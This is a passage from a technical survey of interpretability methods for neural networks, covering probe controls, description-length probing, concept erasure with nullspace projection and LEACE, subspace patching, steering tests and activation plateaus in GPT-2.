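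Random tags work as a control because words recur. If every sentence in a dataset is different, a probe can't use random sentence labels to predict the labels of new sentences, so the labels have to depend on something that repeats. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early the activation came. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

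*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But comparing a probe's results with those on random labels can't rule out that the probe is reading a correlated property, such as sentence length in Li, Wu and Cui's test for propositions.

A low selectivity is also open to question. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Accuracy on random tags depends partly on the embedding, not only on the probe as selectivity assumes, because a probe has to recognise a word to memorise its tag, and some embeddings make words easier to recognise.

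### Counting bits

Accuracy doesn't measure how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort as the fewest bits Alice needs to send the labels to Bob when both have the embeddings but only Alice has the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a label with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014.

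Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total has to include the cost of the probe too. Voita and Titov use two methods to count it. In the *online code*, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels:

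total bits = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, given the probe trained so far)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples makes the later blocks cheap. The *variational code* charges directly for the probe's weights, and charges less for a weight whose exact value doesn't matter.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the length of the online code in thousands of bits. Sending the tags without a probe would take more than 5,000 in the same units.

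| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With the basic word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A word's basic vector is the same in every sentence, and so is its random tag. Its real tag can change, and the vector doesn't indicate whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The random tags still took about 75% more bits than the real ones, because the probe had to learn them word by word.

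The bit count is also steadier than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed the ranking of the first and second layers by accuracy but not by bits. The bit count also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. In another part-of-speech test, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy on a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% on the same design with random weights, but the random version needed 53% more bits.

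By this measure, ELMo's first layer is better than its second for part of speech, at 96 thousand bits against 115 thousand, but the second has higher selectivity. The two results are compatible because part of speech and word identity are both easier to extract from the first layer. The evidence for word identity is that the random tags also take fewer bits to encode from that layer. Which layer is better depends on whether the researcher minds the probe using word identity.

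### An embedding can't add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to restraining probes at all. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, in bits, before seeing the vector R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss per label, −log₂ p, can't fall below H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives at most the true information, and the best probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, choosing a weaker probe for its selectivity only makes the estimate worse. There is also no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language includes remembering a great many words.

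Their argument also undermines probing itself. A network computes its embeddings R from the sentence S alone, and processing can't add information about the label T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If different sentences always get different embeddings, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, and the two quantities are equal. BERT's embeddings of a sentence therefore contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, and no experiment is needed to show this. An encrypted copy of the sentence also contains the same information, though no ordinary probe could read anything from it.

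Taken literally, this makes the word "encoded" almost meaningless, because some method can recover any property of the input from any embedding that keeps the inputs distinct. The claim that an embedding encodes a property is informative only when it specifies the kind of probe and the amount of training data. Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision of real numbers in a computer, but it can matter, as with the embeddings that Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano compressed to 11 bits.

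Pimentel and colleagues still measured how much a strong probe could extract in practice. They trained 50 probes for each estimate, kept the best, and compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so knowing the context removed only another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in just five of 11 languages. Its advantage was larger for grammatical relations between words, but never exceeded about 12%.

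In Turkish, BERT appeared to contain 4.2% less information about part of speech than fastText. That is impossible in theory, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Even strong probes had missed some of the information, presumably because they had too little training data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should focus on how easy a property is to extract, but they don't offer a way to measure this. Voita and Titov's bit count is a reasonable candidate, because it rises with the amount a probe has to learn.

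### Predicting clusters from concepts

An ordinary probe tests one property at a time, and the scores are hard to combine, because 90% on a two-way choice and 60% on a thousand-way choice don't share a scale. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, run the prediction in the opposite direction. They sort image embeddings into 1,000 clusters by distance and label each picture with many concepts at once, including objects, scenes, materials and textures. Most of the labels come from other classifiers trained on human annotations. A linear model then predicts a picture's cluster from its labels, and the score is the information that the labels provide about the cluster:

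I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels)

They rescale this so that the maximum is 100. A high score means the embedding groups pictures in ways that human concepts can describe.

The reverse probe can detect combinations of properties that an ordinary linear probe misses. In one of the paper's examples, red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles form four separate clusters, arranged so that no straight line divides red from blue. A linear probe for colour gets 50%, no better than guessing. The reverse probe predicts every cluster correctly, because colour and shape together identify each one.

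For image networks trained without labels, the scores mostly agreed with ordinary linear probes but ranked some networks differently. A probe for the 1,000 ImageNet classes reached 75.3% on the network DINO and 73.8% on OBoW, but OBoW scored higher on the reverse test, with 71.5 against 68.7 for DINO. The extra concepts also explained some puzzling clusters. For example, two clusters contained French horns, and the labels were enough to distinguish them only after Laina and colleagues added concepts such as "person".

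A version trained with labels scored much higher, at 83.2, but the comparison isn't quite fair because its ImageNet training labels were also among the concepts. The scores also depend on the list of concepts and the number of clusters. Rotating the embedding doesn't change the clusters, so the score, like a neighbour list, can't show whether the coordinates are readable. The test measures whether people have words for the groups in an embedding, which is a more limited kind of interpretability than being able to read the vector.

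### Rebuilding the vector from readable features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, also reverse the direction, but they predict the vector itself. Their *encoding probe* is a linear regression from readable features to activations. Its error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the features fail to reproduce. To measure what one group of features contributes, they remove it, fit the regression again, and see how much the error grows:

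contribution = unexplained variance without the features − unexplained variance with all features

Every contribution is a share of the same variation, so contributions can be compared across properties. They can also be used to separate correlated properties. If a model's activations seem to encode grammatical category only because they encode the word, removing category from the regression should make no difference as long as the word stays in it.

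The main example is wav2vec2, a network that processes recorded speech. At every layer, removing the speaker's identity increased the encoding probe's error less than removing the speech sounds or acoustic measurements such as pitch. By this measure, the speaker matters less to the representation than the speech sounds do, even though ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer.

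A property can be easy to decode and still contribute little to the total variance of an embedding. Suppose one coordinate is 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for another, and a second coordinate varies with the speech sound and has a standard deviation of 10. A probe can identify the speaker perfectly from the first coordinate, which accounts for about 0.01% of the total variance.

The training task changed how much speaker identity and speech sounds each contributed to wav2vec2's top layers. When Shen and colleagues trained one version to identify speakers, speaker identity accounted for nearly all the explained variation in those layers. Speech sounds accounted for almost none, but an ordinary probe could still detect them at well above the baseline. In a version trained to transcribe speech, speaker identity contributed very little to the top layers but could still be decoded.

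They also compared vocabulary with grammar in BERT and two versions of wav2vec2. In all three models, removing information about word meaning and form increased the error more than removing grammatical features did. Removing the grammatical features still increased the error when the word information was left in place, so the models' apparent knowledge of grammar wasn't merely a by-product of knowing the words.

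Shen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing different kinds of feature needs some caution, because they described each word with 100 numbers and the acoustics with only 25. When they compressed the word features to 25 numbers, the contribution of those features in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size. They put more trust in comparisons of the same feature across models. A feature's share of the variance also depends on its scale. In the invented case, stretching the speaker coordinate a hundredfold would raise its share from 0.01% to about 50% without adding any information.

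### Decodable but unused

The share of the variance that a property explains doesn't show whether a network uses it. A network can rely on a property that explains little of the variance, because a later layer can give a large weight to a small signal. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational for this reason, and every kind of probe has the same limit.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the vectors for the parts of the picture that contained objects, but replacing those vectors did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding vectors changed the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count from them.

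Probes can also fail to show where in a model a property matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, using a probe that read activations along a single direction. The probe was informative at every layer from 0 to 15, but its accuracy could not be used to identify layer 5, where changing the activations along that direction had the largest effect.

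A probe's weights are no more reliable than its accuracy as a guide to what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a language model is processing a true or false statement. It used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. The features that aligned best with the probe were not necessarily the ones that influenced the model's behaviour. Considering how the features were activated helped find more of the influential ones, but confirming that the model used them still required removing them and observing what changed.

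## Removing one named property and watching what changes

To find out whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to change that property in the vector and leave the rest unchanged. Adding noise to every coordinate can't do this, because it damages everything at once. A researcher can learn much more by adding noise to only one part of the vector, saying in advance what that part might encode, and comparing the result with a control.

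### Noise in the length or the direction

Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested whether an embedding's length or its direction encodes a given property of a sentence. To remove the information in the direction, they replaced each embedding with a random vector of the same length. To remove the information in the length, they kept each embedding's direction and gave it a random length. They then trained a new probe on the altered embeddings and repeated the procedure 50 times, since both the noise and the probe's starting weights vary. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on completely random vectors.

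The table gives their average scores as AUC, the chance that a probe ranks an input with the target label above one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Property | Embedding | Intact | Random length | Random direction | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | GloVe | 0.9475 | 0.9384 | 0.5481 | 0.5001 |
| Sentence length | BERT | 0.9733 | 0.9730 | 0.5047 | 0.4997 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | GloVe | 0.5017 | 0.5034 | 0.4990 | 0.4996 |
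| Two neighbouring words swapped | BERT | 0.9382 | 0.9371 | 0.5560 | 0.4972 |

With GloVe, a probe that could use only the vector's length still predicted sentence length slightly better than chance. Randomizing the vector's length as well removed this advantage, so the vector's length carries a little of the information. In BERT, the vector's length carries almost no information about sentence length, but it helps show whether someone has swapped two words. Klubička and Kelleher rely on the comparison between the last two columns. They give little weight to the small drop from randomizing the vector's length alone, which appeared on nearly every GloVe task and may be a side effect of the noise.

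The GloVe result arises because a sentence's embedding here is the average of its word vectors, and the more vectors are averaged, the more they cancel out. Longer sentences therefore tend to have shorter vectors (the correlation is −0.38). Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so comparing embeddings this way discards whatever that length encodes.

### Erasing a property

Most properties that people ask about lie along particular directions. Iterative nullspace projection, the method that Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used in *Amnesic Probing*, looks for these directions with probes. A researcher trains a linear probe to predict the property, then subtracts from every vector h the part that lies along the probe's weights w:

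h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

This probe now gives every input the same score. A different probe may still predict the property from what remains of the vector, so the researcher trains a new one on the altered vectors and removes its direction too. The researcher repeats this until a new probe is no more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) instead starts by proving that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a property exactly when every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because, for the usual (convex) loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average vector. If all the averages are equal, the classifier can't do better than giving every input the same answer.

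Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from x.

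Erasing colour from the earlier embedding shows how the two methods differ. The first coordinate represents colour and the second represents shape. This time there are ten objects, and most of the red ones are round.

| Object | Number | Original vector | After LEACE | After nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, round | 4 | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
| Red, square | 1 | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (0, 0) |
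| Blue, round | 1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (0, 0) |
| Blue, square | 4 | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (0, 0) |

The average red vector is (1, 0.6) and the average blue vector is (−1, −0.6). Since colour has its own coordinate, applying the LEACE formula is equivalent to subtracting each colour's average from the objects of that colour, so both averages become (0, 0). Shape is still easy to read, because round objects have positive values and square objects have negative values.

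Nullspace projection starts by removing the first coordinate. Shape alone still predicts the colour of eight objects out of ten, so the next probe can predict colour better than guessing would. The method therefore removes shape as well, which leaves nothing in the embedding.

The example also shows the limits of the LEACE guarantee. A linear classifier trained in the standard way on the erased vectors gives every object the same score. But calling every positive value red would still be right eight times out of ten, because it amounts to guessing colour from shape. A classifier with more than one threshold could recover colour perfectly, since objects at 0.4 and −1.6 are always red and those at 1.6 and −0.4 are always blue.

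Belrose and colleagues tried LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies. After they erased gender, a linear probe could no longer detect it, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the embeddings with gender erased, the gap rose to 0.158.

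Erasure can also make embeddings more useful. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a document's language from its embedding, which made it easier to match summaries of the same Swiss court case written in different languages.

### Testing whether a model misses the property

Elazar and colleagues used erasure to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed a property from the network's final vectors, passed the altered vectors to the layer that predicts the word, and measured how often it was right. Any large edit can lower accuracy, so they also removed an equal number of random directions. With intact vectors, BERT got about 94% of the words right. (The words were visible to the network, which is why the score is so high.)

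| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
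| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

In the first row, removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's score by 87 points. But the edit removed 738 of its 768 dimensions, and the control, which removed 738 random directions, lowered the score nearly as much. Most of the drop therefore can't be attributed to losing grammatical relations in particular. For the 12 parts of speech, targeted removal lowered the score by 32 points and random removal by about four.

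A second control checks whether the edit removed anything besides the named property. Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels back to the erased vectors and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.78% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have removed other information too.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a property's probe accuracy does not predict whether the model uses it. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property was close to zero (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence, because with six properties a correlation has to exceed about 0.89 to be significant. It also ignores the random control. If we count only the damage beyond that of random removal, the figures in the table give a correlation of 0.58. The phrase boundary results are more convincing,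 because a probe found the boundaries 83% to 85% of the time, against about 59% for guessing, yet removing them did no harm.

In a harder version of the test, BERT had to predict hidden words. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. It sometimes replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". These results are much more specific than an overall accuracy drop because they show which predictions depended on the property.

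### Smaller edits

Nullspace projection removes so many directions that the random control can do as much damage as the real edit. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared nullspace projection with newer methods. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT got right.

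| Property removed | Nullspace projection | Its random control | LEACE | Its random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74 | 4.67 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.60 | 4.86 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 72.95 | 90.21 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

In two of the three cases, nullspace projection did less damage than random removal, so it gave no evidence that BERT used the property. It removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for the 45 parts of speech. LEACE removed only 41 and 45, respectively, and the matching random removals hardly affected accuracy. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowered accuracy by about seven points rather than 87. Mean projection, a simpler method that removes the differences between class averages without first rescaling the space, also did more damage than random removal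 in all three cases.

Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. They measured how many bits per byte each model needed to encode new text, so a higher number means worse predictions. For LLaMA 7B, removing random directions left the figure at 0.69, erasing part of speech with LEACE raised it to 1.73, and erasing it with an older method raised it to 3.24. Had they used only the older method, they would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

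Other fields have adopted the random control. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts a property as used by the model only if, among other conditions, erasing it reduces accuracy more than erasing a random subspace does.

### What erasure leaves behind

LEACE removes only what linear classifiers can use, so a network with many layers may be able to use the traces that remain. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers. Probes on later layers recovered most of the information, scoring only about 6 to 13 points lower than usual. If a model performs normally after an edit to an early layer, it may have rebuilt the property.

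Several methods are designed to remove nonlinear traces as well. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, showed that after earlier nonlinear methods were applied to embeddings of the same kind of biographies, a nonlinear classifier could still separate men from women within each profession. Their method trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, and to keep information about the task.

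In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the erased concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer dimensions also makes damage to other information more likely. Nonlinear erasure is also hard to verify. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that earlier methods may remove a property or merely make it harder to find, and offers guarantees that hold under certain conditions on the data. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nonlinear erasure has no general solution, because a vector could contain the property in encrypted form.

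### What goes with it

Correlated properties cause a different problem. In the ten-object example, erasing colour unintentionally moved most of the objects closer to the boundary between round and square, from a distance of 1 to 0.4. Yet among the round objects alone, a single threshold still separates red from blue perfectly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. If two properties correlate, an edit that hides the first from linear classifiers, both overall and within each class of the second, must also destroy all linear information about the second. In the example, equalising the colours' averages separately among round and square objects would remove only the first coordinate. Shape would keep its full margin, but colour would still be partly predictable from shape.

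He and colleagues tested this on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In all four image networks they tried, the attribute was still detectable within classes after LEACE erased it. They also studied chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. A version of LEACE that works within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost.

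A drop in performance after erasing colour may therefore be due to damage to shape. Giving the labels back, as Elazar and colleagues did, helps detect such damage. But their check is imperfect, because the correct labels also helped BERT by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased.

Sometimes it isn't clear what removing a property should mean. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses LEACE for disease symptoms, which a patient may not have. It does not use LEACE for gender or occupation, where a text changes from one value to another and neither value means "absent".

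### A change that wakes a dormant pathway

Instead of erasing a property, a researcher can replace it with its value from another input. If v is a direction of length 1, this edit, called subspace patching, changes the vector h_B of input B to

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

so that it matches input A along v and stays the same in every other direction. If the output changes as though the property had changed, it is tempting to conclude that the network stores the property along v.

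Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden units to show how this can go wrong. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is their weighted sum, with weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

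Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the output for input 5, even though the direction doesn't include the third unit, which normally carries the input. The patch works because the difference in the first unit between the two inputs also changes the second unit, from 0 to 2.

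Deleting a direction can mislead in the same way. Setting the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 to zero changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output to 0, wrongly suggesting that the direction carried the whole signal. LEACE avoids the problem here because it moves vectors only along differences between class averages, and the dormant unit is zero in every class.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 with the kind of sentence that Li and Janson used, in which the model has to predict whether Mary or John receives something. They used an optimiser to search two places for a direction that encodes which name comes first. The first was a hidden layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Its 3,072 values pass through a weight matrix that reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. The second was the residual stream,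 the running vector that successive layers read and add to. The table shows how far each patch shifted the model's preference towards the wrong name, where 100% means that the model has no preference on average.

| What the patch replaced | Hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
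| The entire vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the hidden layer, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole vector slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the hidden layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that a patch can succeed without revealing anything the layer has learned.

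In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They regard it as an ordinary fact about how networks distribute information, and argue that the check for disconnected parts would reject even good explanations. In the three-unit network, the third unit is plainly the right answer. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation a patch along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

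That figure assumes the remainder keeps its reduced length. The formula for a patch requires rescaling the remainder to length 1, which gives 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction has the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. The check can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one when there is only one output, so the toy network provides little evidence of how well the check works in GPT-2.

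Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the hidden-layer patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Both groups agree that such directions are common, but they disagree about whether an explanation of the network should include a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Someone who wants to know what the network normally does has good reason to leave it out.

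### Should every explanation pass an intervention test?

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue that intervention should be a basic test of any interpretability method. If a method correctly identifies a feature for coffee, turning the feature up should make a language model mention coffee, without ruining the rest of its answer.

They tested this on four language models with ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts. The methods included probes, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of a model into scores for the words it might produce next. The tuned lens adds a learned correction to this conversion.

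The probes identified every topic with 100% accuracy on both training and new sentences, but they needed much larger edits than the two lenses to change what the models wrote. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had often learned something that only correlated with the topic in the training sentences. Inaccurate labels hurt the sparse autoencoders. For example, a feature labeled "coffee" sometimes responded to beans. The lenses did best, getting the topic into about 50% to 60% of the answers while keeping the text nearly as coherent as usual. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods.

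The test favours the lenses, because the topics were single words or names and a lens has a feature for every word in the model's vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens when they tried to make the models write in French. A probe can also detect a property accurately but be poor at changing it, because the weights that best detect the property may not point in the direction that changes it. Failure to steer is therefore evidence that the model does not use the property, but much weaker evidence that the vector does not encode it.

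A successful edit doesn't single out one explanation either. The edits made with sparse autoencoders were nearly at right angles to those made with the lenses, even for topics where both worked. Makelov and colleagues' results suggest that an edit may also succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) reduces this risk by restricting edits to the directions along which real vectors vary most. It also distinguishes erasing a variable, which tests whether the model needs it, from moving a vector along the variable's direction, which tests whether the output changes predictably.

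## Measuring sensitivity one direction at a time inside language models

Researchers have to choose a property before they can erase or replace it, but they can measure a model's sensitivity without choosing one. They move an activation along one direction, record how much the model's output changes, and repeat this for many directions. The hope is that the output changes most along the directions the model uses in its computation.

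The accuracy drop leaves out most of this information, because it combines all the directions and reflects only changes in the top answer. Measuring directions separately adds little for a linear classifier, because the weights already give the effect of moving along any of them. In a language model, the later layers are nonlinear, so no single set of weights gives the response, and the output is a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens.

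The usual measure of change in the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

Here P is the model's original prediction for the next token and Q is its prediction after the move. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. Suppose a model gives "good" a probability of 0.90, "fine" 0.08 and "bad" 0.02, and a move changes these to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The top word is still "good", so accuracy doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.23. Some researchers instead measure how far the move shifts the activations in a late layer.

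### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2-small on ten-token pieces of web text and changed an early activation for the last token. In one version of the experiment, they rotated the activation towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the tip of the vector by 68% of the vector's length (2 × sin 20°). They call this flat region around a real activation an activation plateau, and they found none when they started from an artificial vector drawn from a normal distribution.

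Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that plateaus come from error correction, because interference from superposition could build up from layer to layer unless the network corrected small amounts of it. But a commenter on their report argued that simpler assumptions, without superposition, would produce the same results. Heimersheim and Mendel also acknowledge that the experiment may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike those it normally produces. This is the same distribution-shift problem that affects accuracy drops.

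In a second experiment, moving a real activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random vector with matching statistics. The researchers took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to its own features, because the difference between two real activations should consist of features. They later became less confident in this result because of a problem with the comparison.

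### Choosing a fair random direction

The problem, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024) describe in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, is that moving towards a target also removes part of the starting point. If x is the original activation and t is the target, then a fraction s of the way along the path the vector is

(1 − s)x + st

Moving an activation x halfway toward another activation removes half of x, so the change in output combines the effect of adding something new with the effect of removing what was there. Lee and Heimersheim instead added the difference between two other activations to x, which leaves x intact.

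The test used about two million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2-small. Directions computed by subtracting the original activation changed the output more than directions computed without that subtraction. Without it, differences between real activations had nearly the same effect as differences between random vectors with the same mean and covariance. The gap in the earlier comparison therefore evidently depended on the subtraction, but the subtraction alone can't explain the gap, because both directions included it.

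The distribution of the random noise also matters, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Perturbing GPT-2's activations along a direction chosen uniformly at random changed its output less than perturbing them along a random direction that matched the covariance of real activations. A researcher who compares a candidate feature only with uniform noise may therefore conclude that the feature is special when it merely points in a direction along which activations normally vary a lot.

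This helps to explain a puzzling result about sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct vectors inexactly. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with their reconstructions and found that the output changed far more than when he substituted random points at the same distance from the originals. The errors seemed to damage something especially important to the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this difference, but it mostly disappeared when they used their better-matched random directions. The agreement varied between layers, but at layer 6 reconstruction errors had nearly the same effect as matched random changes, so they seem no more damaging there than ordinary variation of the same size.

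The directions of individual autoencoder features also stand out less against the better baseline. All of them affected the output more than uniform noise did, but only some affected it more than the matched directions did. Features from sparser autoencoders, which use fewer features for each vector, had larger effects. Features from autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output had the smallest effect of the three types tested, although that training might have been expected to make them matter most. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these features are spread more evenly over all directions, as uniform noise is. These comparisons use averages, and the pattern was less clear in individual curves.

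### Artificial activations pass one test and fail another

If autoencoder features are the real components of activations, it should be possible to build a convincing activation from them. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. One method replaced each feature of a real activation with another that is active about as often. A second method also matched how similar the features' directions were to the strongest feature's direction.

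They then moved real activations towards these artificial ones in steps of 0.5 (a typical activation has a length of about 56) and recorded the step at which a late layer changed most sharply. The table's last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Target of the move | Average step of sharpest change | Difference from real targets |
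|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0.00 |
| Features matched for frequency and similarity | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Features matched for frequency only | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random vector | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The second recipe came close to matching real activations, so the relationships between features seem to matter as well as the features themselves. But part of its advantage came from distance, because vectors made with the first recipe were further from the starting points. The gap narrowed when Giglemiani and colleagues scaled the steps to the distance. Their test also removes part of the original activation as it moves towards a target.

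Next they started from the artificial activations and moved towards random vectors. Real activations had the flattest plateaus, and neither type of artificial activation fully reproduced them. The autoencoder's reconstruction error explained little of the difference. An artificial activation can therefore resemble a real one when it is the end point of a perturbation but not when it is the starting point, which the first test alone would not show.

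Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found an even clearer difference in larger models. They passed vectors through a block of layers and compared their lengths before and after. Natural activations usually grew moderately, while artificial ones with the same mean and covariance often shrank. At the best layer, the change in length alone distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. After more layers, the artificial vectors began to grow like natural ones, as expected if the model corrects errors.

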